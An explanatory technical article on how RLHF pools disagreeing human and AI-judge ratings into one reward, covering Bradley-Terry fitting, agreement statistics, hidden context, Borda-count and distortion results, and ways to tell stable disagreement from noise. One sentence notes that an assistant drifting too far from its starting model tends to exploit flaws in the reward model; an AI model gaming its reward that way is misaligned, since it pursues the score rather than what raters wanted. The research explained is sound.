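# Disagreement among human raters in training reward models and AI feedback: telling signal from noise and using context

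## How many people's ratings become one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. Developers use it where most people can recognise good output but nobody can write an exact rule for it. A language model trained only on large bodies of text will continue whatever text it receives, and RLHF is one of the steps that turn it into an assistant that answers questions helpfully. Raters, often paid contractors, compare or score the AI's answers. They often disagree about which of two answers is better, yet the standard method ends with a single number for each answer.

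### From comparisons to an assistant

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip looked better. They fitted a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, to those choices and trained the robot or game player to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

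*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting assistant then produced four to nine answers to each of many prompts, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, because each answer is compared with every other once. The researchers used comparisons from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of a prediction of the next word. In the final step, the assistant answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person rated the answers in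 this step, so the assistant could not learn anything from the comparisons that the reward model had not learned.

In production the cycle rarely runs only once. Developers keep updating the comparisons and the reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters supply choices and the reward model has to produce scores, so developers need an assumption that links the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

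$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2 in A's favor means that about 88% of choices should go to A. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates how likely each is to win.

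Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the other and large when the order is wrong. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

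Suppose a hundred raters compare A and B, and 60 choose A. Write Δ for the reward gap. The average loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -0.6 \ln \sigma(\Delta) - 0.4 \ln \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its slope is σ(Δ) − 0.6, so the minimum lies where σ(Δ) = 0.6, which gives Δ = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Two very different groups of people could have produced that tally. In one, all hundred find the answers nearly equal, and each would pick A six times out of ten. In the other, 60 are certain that A is better, 40 are certain that B is, and nobody would change their answer if asked again. Both groups give the same counts, and therefore the same loss and the same fitted reward gap of 0.41.

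Asking raters how strongly they prefer one response would help a little, and many projects do ask. Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes rating forms with five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but notes that developers who use them commonly reduce the result to a binary choice before training the reward model. Many projects also have no tally of votes on each comparison. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons, for example, were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money. A 60/40 split among raters then shows up only across many similar prompts, each with one verdict, and the reward model averages over them.

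The last stage of training can considerably enlarge a small gap in raters' preferences. Liu and colleagues write its aim as maximizing the expected reward minus a penalty, which is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's answer probabilities are from those of the model it started from. The penalty limits this drift because an assistant that drifts too far tends to find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the start, and the reward model reflects a 60/40 split among raters in favor of A, then with τ = 1 the assistant gives A 60% of the time. With τ = 0.1 the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, roughly 58 to 1, and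 A appears 98% of the time. This hardly matters if all the raters were mildly unsure, but if they were in two camps, the 40% who prefer B now almost always get the answer they reject.

### AI feedback in place of raters

Collecting comparisons from people is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that each one costs at least a US dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a language model's judgement costs less than a cent. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model, called an AI judge, and every later step can stay the same.

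An early large example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which human raters still compared answers for helpfulness but a language model compared them for harmlessness. The model received the conversation, two answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, such as an instruction to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities the model gave to "(A)" and "(B)" directly as the label. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human ones.

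Here a label of 0.6 reflects one model's uncertainty under one principle rather than disagreement among people. Training on these graded labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and clamping them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label in that range corresponds to a reward gap of at most the same 0.41.

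Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Having an off-the-shelf language model score answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model, did better than their standard version with AI feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise and more bias. A consistent judge gives uniform labels even on a question that divides people, but it does so by applying the same leaning every time.

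### Voting, filtering and measuring agreement

When several raters have judged the same pair, developers usually combine their labels into one. The simplest method is majority voting, which keeps the most common label and discards the others. In the example above, a vote turns the 60/40 split into a win for A. The loss for that pair then keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it, and only the rest of the data and the limits on training keep the gap from growing. The vote also loses the information, reflected in the earlier gap of 0.41, that the raters were not unanimous. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a more laborious alternative called harmonisation, in which raters discuss each disagreement or a further rater breaks the tie.

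Other projects throw contested items away. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, collected three to five ratings per item and kept the three closest to each other. If even those lay more than two points apart on the scale of preference strength, it dropped the item because the task was "overly subjective" or raters had missed something important. The rule does not distinguish between these two quite different problems. Items on which mild preferences cancelled out stayed in the public release but not in the reward model's training data. The same two-point limit removed 10% of tasks from the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), and *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because its raters, a small group of PhD students, reached no consensus. Unfiltered data can contain far more disagreement, about 39% of pairs in one dataset that *Diverging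 Preferences* (2024) examines.

To say how much raters agree, researchers prefer a statistic that allows for luck, because two people who answer a two-way question at random will still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

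Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score drastically. Kraus and Kroll compared two automatic filters that flag controversial questions, treating each filter as a rater. The filters gave the same verdict on 87% of 7,795 questions. Both left most questions unflagged, so chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement, and kappa was only 0.09. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which would give a kappa of around 0.45 if chance agreement was one half.

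Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more. A weighted form of kappa counts large differences more heavily than small ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024) uses this form because its ratings run from 0 to 4, and a disagreement between 0 and 4 is worse than one between 0 and 1.

High agreement scores need careful interpretation. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.843 after filtering out outlying ratings and contested items, and 0.878 after also removing items with no overall preference. Part of that rise comes from the filtering itself, which removes ratings that disagree. High agreement also doesn't make labels useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence whose designers focused so heavily on agreement that the study put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker,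 Texas Ranger*.

### Noise, signal and context

Kappa measures how much raters disagree, but not why. Kraus and Kroll distinguish between noise and signal. Noise is "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label of a piece of data", such as variation caused by a lapse of attention, an unclear guideline, or a slip of the mouse. Signal is disagreement that comes from the task itself, because raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to do it.

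In their account, whether to expect noise or reasonable disagreement depends on the task. Counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Saying what a blurred photograph shows leaves some room for reasonable disagreement even under good guidelines, and deciding whether a remark is sexist leaves a great deal. They add that some noise is always present, so they reject the view that all responses to a subjective question are equally valid.

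Sorting tasks into types works less well for AI answers than for single labels. One answer may get a date wrong but have a warmer tone, so a single comparison mixes a checkable fact with a matter of taste, and we can't tell from the task's type which of the two the raters disagreed about.

The 2017 work on robots and games already allowed for some noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, so no predicted preference could exceed 95%. They counted a tie as half a vote for each option and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. Their model did not account for attentive raters who disagree because they want different things.

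Such raters often differ because they have different situations in mind. Suppose someone asks an assistant what a raised potassium level means. One answer gives reference ranges, the changes to look for on a heart trace and the thresholds for treatment. The other explains in plain words what potassium does and advises a call to the clinic that ordered the test. A rater who pictures a doctor asking will choose the technical answer, and a rater who pictures a worried patient will choose the plain one. Both have judged well, but they assumed different contexts. Context here means anything a judgement depends on beyond the prompt and the answers, such as the user's purpose, the criterion applied or who is judging. The two raters might have agreed if the prompt had named the user's profession.

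The InstructGPT contractors were told to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear, but they could not see where a prompt came from or who would read the reply. Researchers call such information "hidden context" when it affects a rating but the reward model does not receive it.

### From error to something worth keeping

For decades, researchers who build software for human language wanted one correct "gold" label per item and treated disagreement as a fault in the data. This seemed to suit early tasks such as tagging parts of speech. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces how that view changed, citing Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie" among the works that treated disagreement as often unavoidable and legitimate. In 2022 Barbara Plank, a co-author of *Position*, named the legitimate part "human label variation" to distinguish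 it from misread instructions and wrong clicks.

Raters disagreed even on tasks that had looked objective. A hundred people judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence saying that technological advances generally do. Eighty-two said that it follows, 17 that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one that it conflicts. They split over whether a general statement about technology covers electronics. A label that includes the 17 votes carries information about the sentence that the majority label lacks. On this view, disagreement is useful because it can make models better.

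Xu and colleagues go further and call the variation an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They argue that because ratings now shape assistants that advise very many people, datasets should preserve the spread of human values whether or not accuracy improves. They ask dataset builders to recruit raters who reflect the target population and to publish every rater's label, as *HelpSteer2* did after first releasing only averages. Where a single decision is unavoidable, they point to the courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions alongside it.

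This argument is about values and includes no new experiments. Anyone who fully accepts it must still decide which ratings were mistakes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this remains difficult, because raters' written reasons help explain a disagreement but don't fully settle whether it was an error.

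## Theory: what a single reward learns when context is hidden

Some raters pictured a doctor reading the answers about potassium and others pictured a patient, but the reward model is trained on all their choices together and must give each answer a single score. With enough choices, we can derive mathematically which answer will score higher. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the central results in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

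### Utility with an unseen part

The usual theory assumes that each answer a has a utility u(a), a number for how good it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) instead, where z stands for the hidden context. The value of z varies from one comparison to the next. In each comparison the rater picks the answer with the higher utility given z, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. Leaving ties aside, the share of comparisons that answer a wins against answer b is

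$$p(a,b) = P_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big]$$

These shares are all that the pooled comparisons reveal, however many of them a developer collects.

Many kinds of disagreement fit this description. When raters have different tastes or values, z is the rater's identity, and when they apply different criteria, z is the criterion. For example, a reward model trained on Anthropic's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons does not receive as input which criterion decided a given pair. Random error also fits if z is a new random amount that the rater adds to the true worth of each answer before choosing. If these errors are normally distributed, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, an older model closely related to Bradley-Terry.

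Because z is so broad, it covers both lapses of attention and conflicts of values. The theory therefore describes what happens to disagreement without separating the noise from the signal.

### Why the reward follows a voting rule

The main theorem says that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average share of wins against all the answers:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

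Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of answers, and an answer scores one half against itself. The name comes from an election method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below that candidate.

The proof extends the earlier calculation for two answers, where training settled at the reward gap whose predicted share of wins equalled the observed 60%. With many answers, the slope of the loss is zero when, for every answer a,

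$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the total wins that the rewards predict for $a$, and the right side is the total it actually gets. Since the predicted total rises with $r_a$, an answer with more total wins must have a higher reward. Only the totals have to match, so the reward model can be wrong about particular pairs.

A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues agreed closely with the theorem. They numbered the alternatives from 0 to 1. Alternatives below 0.8 were safe, with a utility equal to their number. Each alternative from 0.8 upwards was a gamble with an equal chance of yielding twice its number or nothing, so its average utility was still its number. The gamble at 1 therefore had the highest average utility, but it won only about 55% of its comparisons, while a safe alternative just below 0.8 won about 90%. The learned rewards were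 higher for the safe alternative.

Borda count also differs from majority rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red earns 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so training would favor red even though three of the five like blue best. If green were not on the list, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Including an option that nobody ranks first changes the winner, so a reward model's ranking can depend on which other answers the developer included.

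The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that if rewards are instead limited to weighted sums of fixed features, Bradley-Terry fitting can rank one answer above another even when every voter prefers the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates this result. Language models learn their own features and are far more flexible, so Borda count is probably a better guide to what they do, but it is still an idealisation.

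### When the result matches average utility

A natural standard for a pooled reward is average utility, the mean of u(a, z) over the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training ranks answers by average utility if the amount hidden context adds to or subtracts from each answer's utility is independent across answers and follows the same distribution for all of them, along with some further mild conditions. Careless clicking may come close to meeting these conditions, but the potassium answers do not, because the same fact about the reader makes one answer better and the other worse.

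Their example of a failure is a company whose assistant helps high-school students with college admissions. The company trains it on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of students gain 10 units of utility from an answer that covers the grant, compared with one that leaves it out, and that the other 80% lose 1 unit because the information is clutter to them. The average effect of covering it is

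$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = +1.2$$

If every student chooses the answer that suits them, however, the answer with the grant wins 20% of comparisons, and the learned reward gap is

$$\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$$

The gap has the wrong sign, and it would be the same if the low-income students gained 2 units or 1,000, because a choice between two answers records only which one is better. Reinforcement learning then widens the gap, as it did for the 60/40 split. With equal starting odds and τ = 0.1, the odds of covering the grant become about one in a million.

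A better training method could not always fix this, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with two hypothetical worlds. In both, answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. People split evenly between A and B in both worlds, so any method that uses only these comparisons must give the same ranking in both, and that ranking will be wrong in one of them.

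The proof would not apply to numerical ratings. Fitting scores by least squares recovers the average score for each answer, which is the average utility if a 7 from one rater means the same as a 7 from another. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping the comparisons but replacing the single reward with a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of rewards for each answer. The spread of that range can at least flag the answers on which hidden context matters.

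### Compromises that suit nobody

Pooling can also favor an answer that is nobody's first choice. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two people who compare coffees served at random temperatures. One loves iced coffee and supplies 40% of the comparisons, and the other loves hot coffee and supplies 60%. The data do not record who made which choice. A model trained as if one person had made every choice learned to serve lukewarm coffee.

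This happens because people hardly notice a small change near their favorite temperature but notice every degree far from it. A small step from one person's favorite towards the middle therefore loses few of that person's votes and reliably wins votes from the other person.

The researchers found the same effect in language. One simulated rater preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and another preferred 30 to 50. A language model trained on a mixture of their choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either rater's taste would. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, training reproduced both lengths. The distortion therefore came from treating two people's choices as one person's, not from the variety in what they liked. In the coffee simulation, the researchers also separated the two drinkers without knowing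 who had made each choice, but the technique failed on the sentences.

Lukewarm coffee can be the best choice when two people who like different temperatures must share one pot. If they are equally particular, and each one's displeasure grows with the square of the distance from their favorite temperature, the midpoint gives the highest average utility. But an assistant talks to one person at a time, so it usually doesn't have to give different people the same compromise.

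### Incentives to misreport

A rater who knows how the votes are counted can gain by lying. In the earlier example of five people and their colors, if two of blue's three supporters claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 points, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models trained in the standard way inherit this well-known weakness of Borda count.

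More elaborate methods are also open to manipulation. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods that estimate a separate reward for each rater. One aims for the highest average utility, and the other for the best result for the worst-off rater. Neither is strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes do better by misreporting. In the worst case for the method that targets average utility, one dishonest rater can destroy nearly all the value of the result by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

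With k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility. The proof draws on a classic voting theorem that largely limits strategyproof rules to following one fixed voter or considering only two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit by adding assumptions about what the assistant can do. They take the median of the raters' estimated weights for each feature, so a rater who exaggerates has little effect on the result.

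Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe misreporting as a harm that one participant imposes on the others. They prove that two simple procedures prevent it. One takes a vote on each query and counts only the direction of each person's preference. The other, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and follows their preferences. Both work by ignoring how strongly people feel, so neither helps the low-income students much. The model would never mention the grant under a majority vote, and would mention it a fifth of the time under random dictatorship.

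These theorems show what could happen, but they do not measure how often raters misreport. Customers whose feedback trains the assistant they use have more reason to misreport than contractors on an hourly wage, who have little.

### How much average utility can be lost

The college example assumed that students never choose the worse answer. Mistakes can help because people who choose noisily make fewer of them when more is at stake, so the pooled shares carry some information about strength of preference. Suppose each student follows their own Bradley-Terry model and chooses the grant answer with probability σ(10) if they need it and σ(−1) if they do not. The grant answer then wins about 42% of comparisons instead of 20%. If differences in utility had a tenth of that influence on choices, it would win about 53%, and the learned ranking would be right.

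Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turned this into a general measure of loss called distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a training method achieves, for the population where the method does worst. A distortion of 1 means the method achieves the best possible average utility, and 2 means it may achieve only half. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where a larger β means more reliable choices.

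If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited users. The proof resembles the college example. A small minority gives one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the majority gives the special answer 0 and all the others a tiny positive amount. With suitable group sizes every comparison splits evenly, and nothing in the data singles out the answer with the highest average.

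If a user picks their least favorite answer over their favorite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in comparisons, attains this bound. For ordinary RLHF with no limit on how far the assistant may drift from its starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most the square of the bound, here about 5.5.

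When drift from the starting model is limited, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the cases where this happens, most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the two answers the assistant will have to choose between.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that such losses require a mismatch between the distribution of the compared answers and that of the starting model's own answers. Without a mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. With one, the distortion also grows with the size of the mismatch. This is fairly reassuring for projects like InstructGPT, whose contractors ranked answers that the assistant itself had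 produced, but less so for a developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers. Even the best guarantee allows the average user to get less than half of the achievable utility, and a minority can be served badly even when the average is good.

### Votes or strength of preference

The standard method amounts to majority rule when there are only two answers, but not when there are three, as the color example shows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that RLHF can fail to choose an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each pair, as in most of the InstructGPT data. But on a question that divides people,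 one label is weak evidence of what the majority thinks.

A stronger defence is that counting votes avoids comparing one person's utility with another's. The 10 and the −1 in the college example are made up, and nobody knows how to measure the real utilities on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile, which is the share of all answers it beats in each rater's own ranking, averaged over raters. Each rater therefore contributes a number between 0 and 1, and stronger preferences don't give a rater more weight.

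Average utility has no such cap. Suppose 1% of raters are fanatics who would gain 1,000 units of utility from an assistant that preaches their cause, and everyone else would lose 5. The average effect is 10 − 4.95, or about +5, so an assistant that maximises average utility would preach. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. If raters reported how strongly they felt, they would also have good reason to exaggerate.

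The case for averages rests on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Wojtowicz and colleagues invoke. Under the theorem, if a society's choices under risk meet economists' standard of consistency for a rational person, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, which determine how much the fanatics count.

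No experiment can settle how preferences should be pooled, because there is no correct pooled answer to check against. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) note that social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, judge voting rules by the principles they satisfy. The defence of vote-like pooling is convincing when strong preferences reflect zeal, but not when they reflect need. Comparisons alone cannot show whether a minority is needy or zealous, but a fact about the raters, such as family income, sometimes can.

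### What changes when some context is visible

If the college assistant knew each student's income, it could tell the 20% about the grant and spare everyone else. Average utility would then be 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 1.2 for telling everyone and 0 for telling no one. Nobody would have to weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion results to assistants that know which groups a user belongs to. Its method learns from one comparison per user and achieves the optimal bound for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly everyone in it has the same favorite answer and the limit on drift allows the assistant to give that answer. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the earlier bound still applies.

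They tried the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they generated one comparison per person. They grouped people by traits including age, gender, coffee expertise and working from home. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12. Training on everyone's pooled preferences raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random serving did. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, so the size of the gain may not carry over to groups chosen without looking at the data.

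## Theory: which ratings can separate stable disagreement from noise

Telling an assistant which group a user belongs to helps only if the groups want different things. If raters disagree because they choose almost at random, the assistant has nothing to adapt to, and the developer should average out the noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which ways of collecting ratings can tell these two cases apart.

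### What a forced choice leaves out

They assume that each rater has a stable type, meaning anything lasting that affects their judgement, such as their values, their taste or how they read the task. A rater who sees answers A and B may prefer A, prefer B, or have no strict preference, and may respond differently on another occasion. Let m be the chance that a rater prefers A minus the chance that they prefer B. Then m is 1 for a rater who always prefers A, −1 for one who always prefers B, and 0 for one who leans neither way.

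Three quantities then describe how a population of raters responds to one pair of answers:

- The average preference, μ, is the mean of m over all raters.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across raters.
- The no-preference share, α, is the average chance that a rater has no strict preference.

Persistent disagreement is the variance of the raters' leanings, not of their votes. If every rater has m = 0, the votes split evenly, but τ is zero because the raters all have the same leaning.

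Most rating forms make people pick A or B even if they prefer neither. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater in this position tosses a fair coin. The chance that a vote goes to A is then

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. If each vote comes from a different, unidentified rater, a developer can therefore learn only the average preference, however many votes there are.

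An even split between answers A and B could come from three different populations. In a coin-toss population, each rater forms a preference on the spot and is equally likely to prefer either answer. In a two-camp population, half the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. In a no-preference population, no rater prefers either answer, and each picks one only because the form requires a choice.

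| Population | μ, τ, α | Votes for A | Raters who change their answer when asked again | Raters who use an "I can't choose" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two-camp | 0, 1, 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No-preference | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real populations can be mixtures of these, and Saravanan and colleagues prove exactly which mixtures are compatible with a given vote:

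$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

In the earlier example of a 60/40 split, μ is 0.2. Persistent disagreement is zero if the raters are all equally unsure, and 0.96 if they form two camps that never change their answers. The same split arises if 20 of 100 raters are certain of A and the other 80 have no preference, since half of those 80 will pick A by chance.

A developer might want to average the votes in a coin-toss population, personalise the assistant when there are two camps, and ask for more information when nobody has a preference. The developer cannot choose among these actions from forced votes alone. If two populations produce the same votes but require different actions, any rule that uses only those votes will choose the wrong action at least half the time for at least one of them.

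The proof treats each pair of answers separately and assumes nothing about how a rater's choices on different pairs are related. Developers who do assume a relationship can sometimes learn more, as in the simulation that separated two anonymous coffee drinkers. But the simulation failed on sentences, which shows that relying on such assumptions is risky.

### Asking the same rater twice

Asking some raters to judge the same pair again reveals persistent disagreement. To see why, score a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1. The product of two votes is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is

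$$P(\text{differ}) = \frac{1-E[\text{product}]}{2}$$

where E means the average. Two different raters vote independently, and each vote averages μ, so the product averages μ². The rate of disagreement between raters is therefore

$$D_{\text{between}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}$$

Now take one rater with leaning m who votes twice. If the second vote is a fresh judgement, the product averages m² for that rater. Over all raters, m² averages μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The rate at which raters disagree with themselves is

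$$D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

Subtracting gives

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose that two different raters disagree 40% of the time, and that a rater asked twice gives different answers 10% of the time. The gap is 0.3, and persistent disagreement, τ, is twice the gap, or 0.6. These figures would fit a population in which three quarters of raters lean towards A, one quarter lean towards B, and each rater follows their leaning about 95% of the time. If raters never changed their answers, τ would be 0.8, the maximum possible with 40% disagreement between raters. If they contradicted themselves 35% of the time, τ would be only 0.1, and most of the disagreement would be noise.

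The formula also holds for averages over many pairs of answers, because it involves only a subtraction. A developer with very few votes on each pair can therefore estimate how much of the disagreement about a topic, such as medicine, is persistent, without learning which questions cause it. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated votes for only a small part of a dataset and single votes for the rest.

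### What an "I can't choose" option adds

Repeated votes can't distinguish a coin-toss population from one with no preference, because raters in both change their answer half the time. An "I can't choose" option can distinguish them. The share of raters who use it is α, and the share who choose A minus the share who choose B is μ. But the option alone can't distinguish a coin-toss population from one split into two camps, because raters in both always choose A or B. Measuring all three quantities requires both the option and repeated votes.

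The option also protects the estimate of average preference. Raters who have no preference but must choose may not pick each answer equally often. Suppose half the raters have no preference but pick the longer answer 70% of the time when forced to choose, while the other half split evenly. The longer answer then wins 60% of the votes, although raters on average don't prefer it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when this bias is unknown, even μ can't be recovered from forced votes.

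A single button still merges ties with cases where the rater cannot compare the answers, and having a button for each would separate the two. The distinction matters because the assistant can give either of two equally good answers, whereas a rater who cannot compare the two answers about potassium may only need to know whether a doctor or a patient is asking.

If raters see the same pair twice and can decline to choose each time, the results also show whether the same people keep declining, and whether their preferences differ from other raters' when they do choose.

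This assumes that raters use the no-preference option only when they have no strict preference. But a hurried rater may choose it to avoid reading two long answers, and a conscientious one may feel obliged to pick a side, in which case the no-preference share would partly measure effort.

### A rule for averaging, personalising or asking

Saravanan and colleagues turn these measurements into a simple rule with two thresholds, one for α and one for τ:

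1. If α is above its threshold, query, which means collecting richer feedback or holding off from a judgement.
2. If α is at or below its threshold but τ is above its own, personalise.
3. If both are at or below their thresholds, denoise, which means treating the disagreement as noise to average out.

For an assistant, querying could mean asking the user what they need. The rule checks α before τ as a precaution, so that a developer does not personalise or average when many raters had no preference. The theory does not determine the thresholds, which depend on how bad it is to ask an unnecessary question or to give an answer that suits the wrong person.

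The number of ratings needed depends on how close the true values are to the thresholds. Let Γ be the smallest such distance, Q the number of pairs of answers, and δ the acceptable chance of choosing the wrong action for any of them. For each pair, the following numbers are enough:

$$n_{\text{repeat}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{single}} \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{option}} \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

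Here $n_{\text{repeat}}$ is the number of raters who vote twice, $n_{\text{single}}$ is the number of ordinary forced votes, and $n_{\text{option}}$ is the number of votes that allow "I can't choose" as an answer. For a single pair with Γ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, $n_{\text{repeat}}$ is about 15,300, $n_{\text{single}}$ is about 61,300 and $n_{\text{option}}$ is about 960, all more than any developer would collect for one pair.

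The formulas are worst-case guarantees, and useful estimates need far less data. In the example with 40% and 10% disagreement, 100 raters voting twice and 512 single votes would give an estimate of τ with a standard error of about 0.07, which is enough to tell 0.6 from zero but not from 0.5. With only a few single votes per pair, the simplest estimate of τ is too low on average, by up to 0.2 with five votes, but Saravanan and colleagues give a correction.

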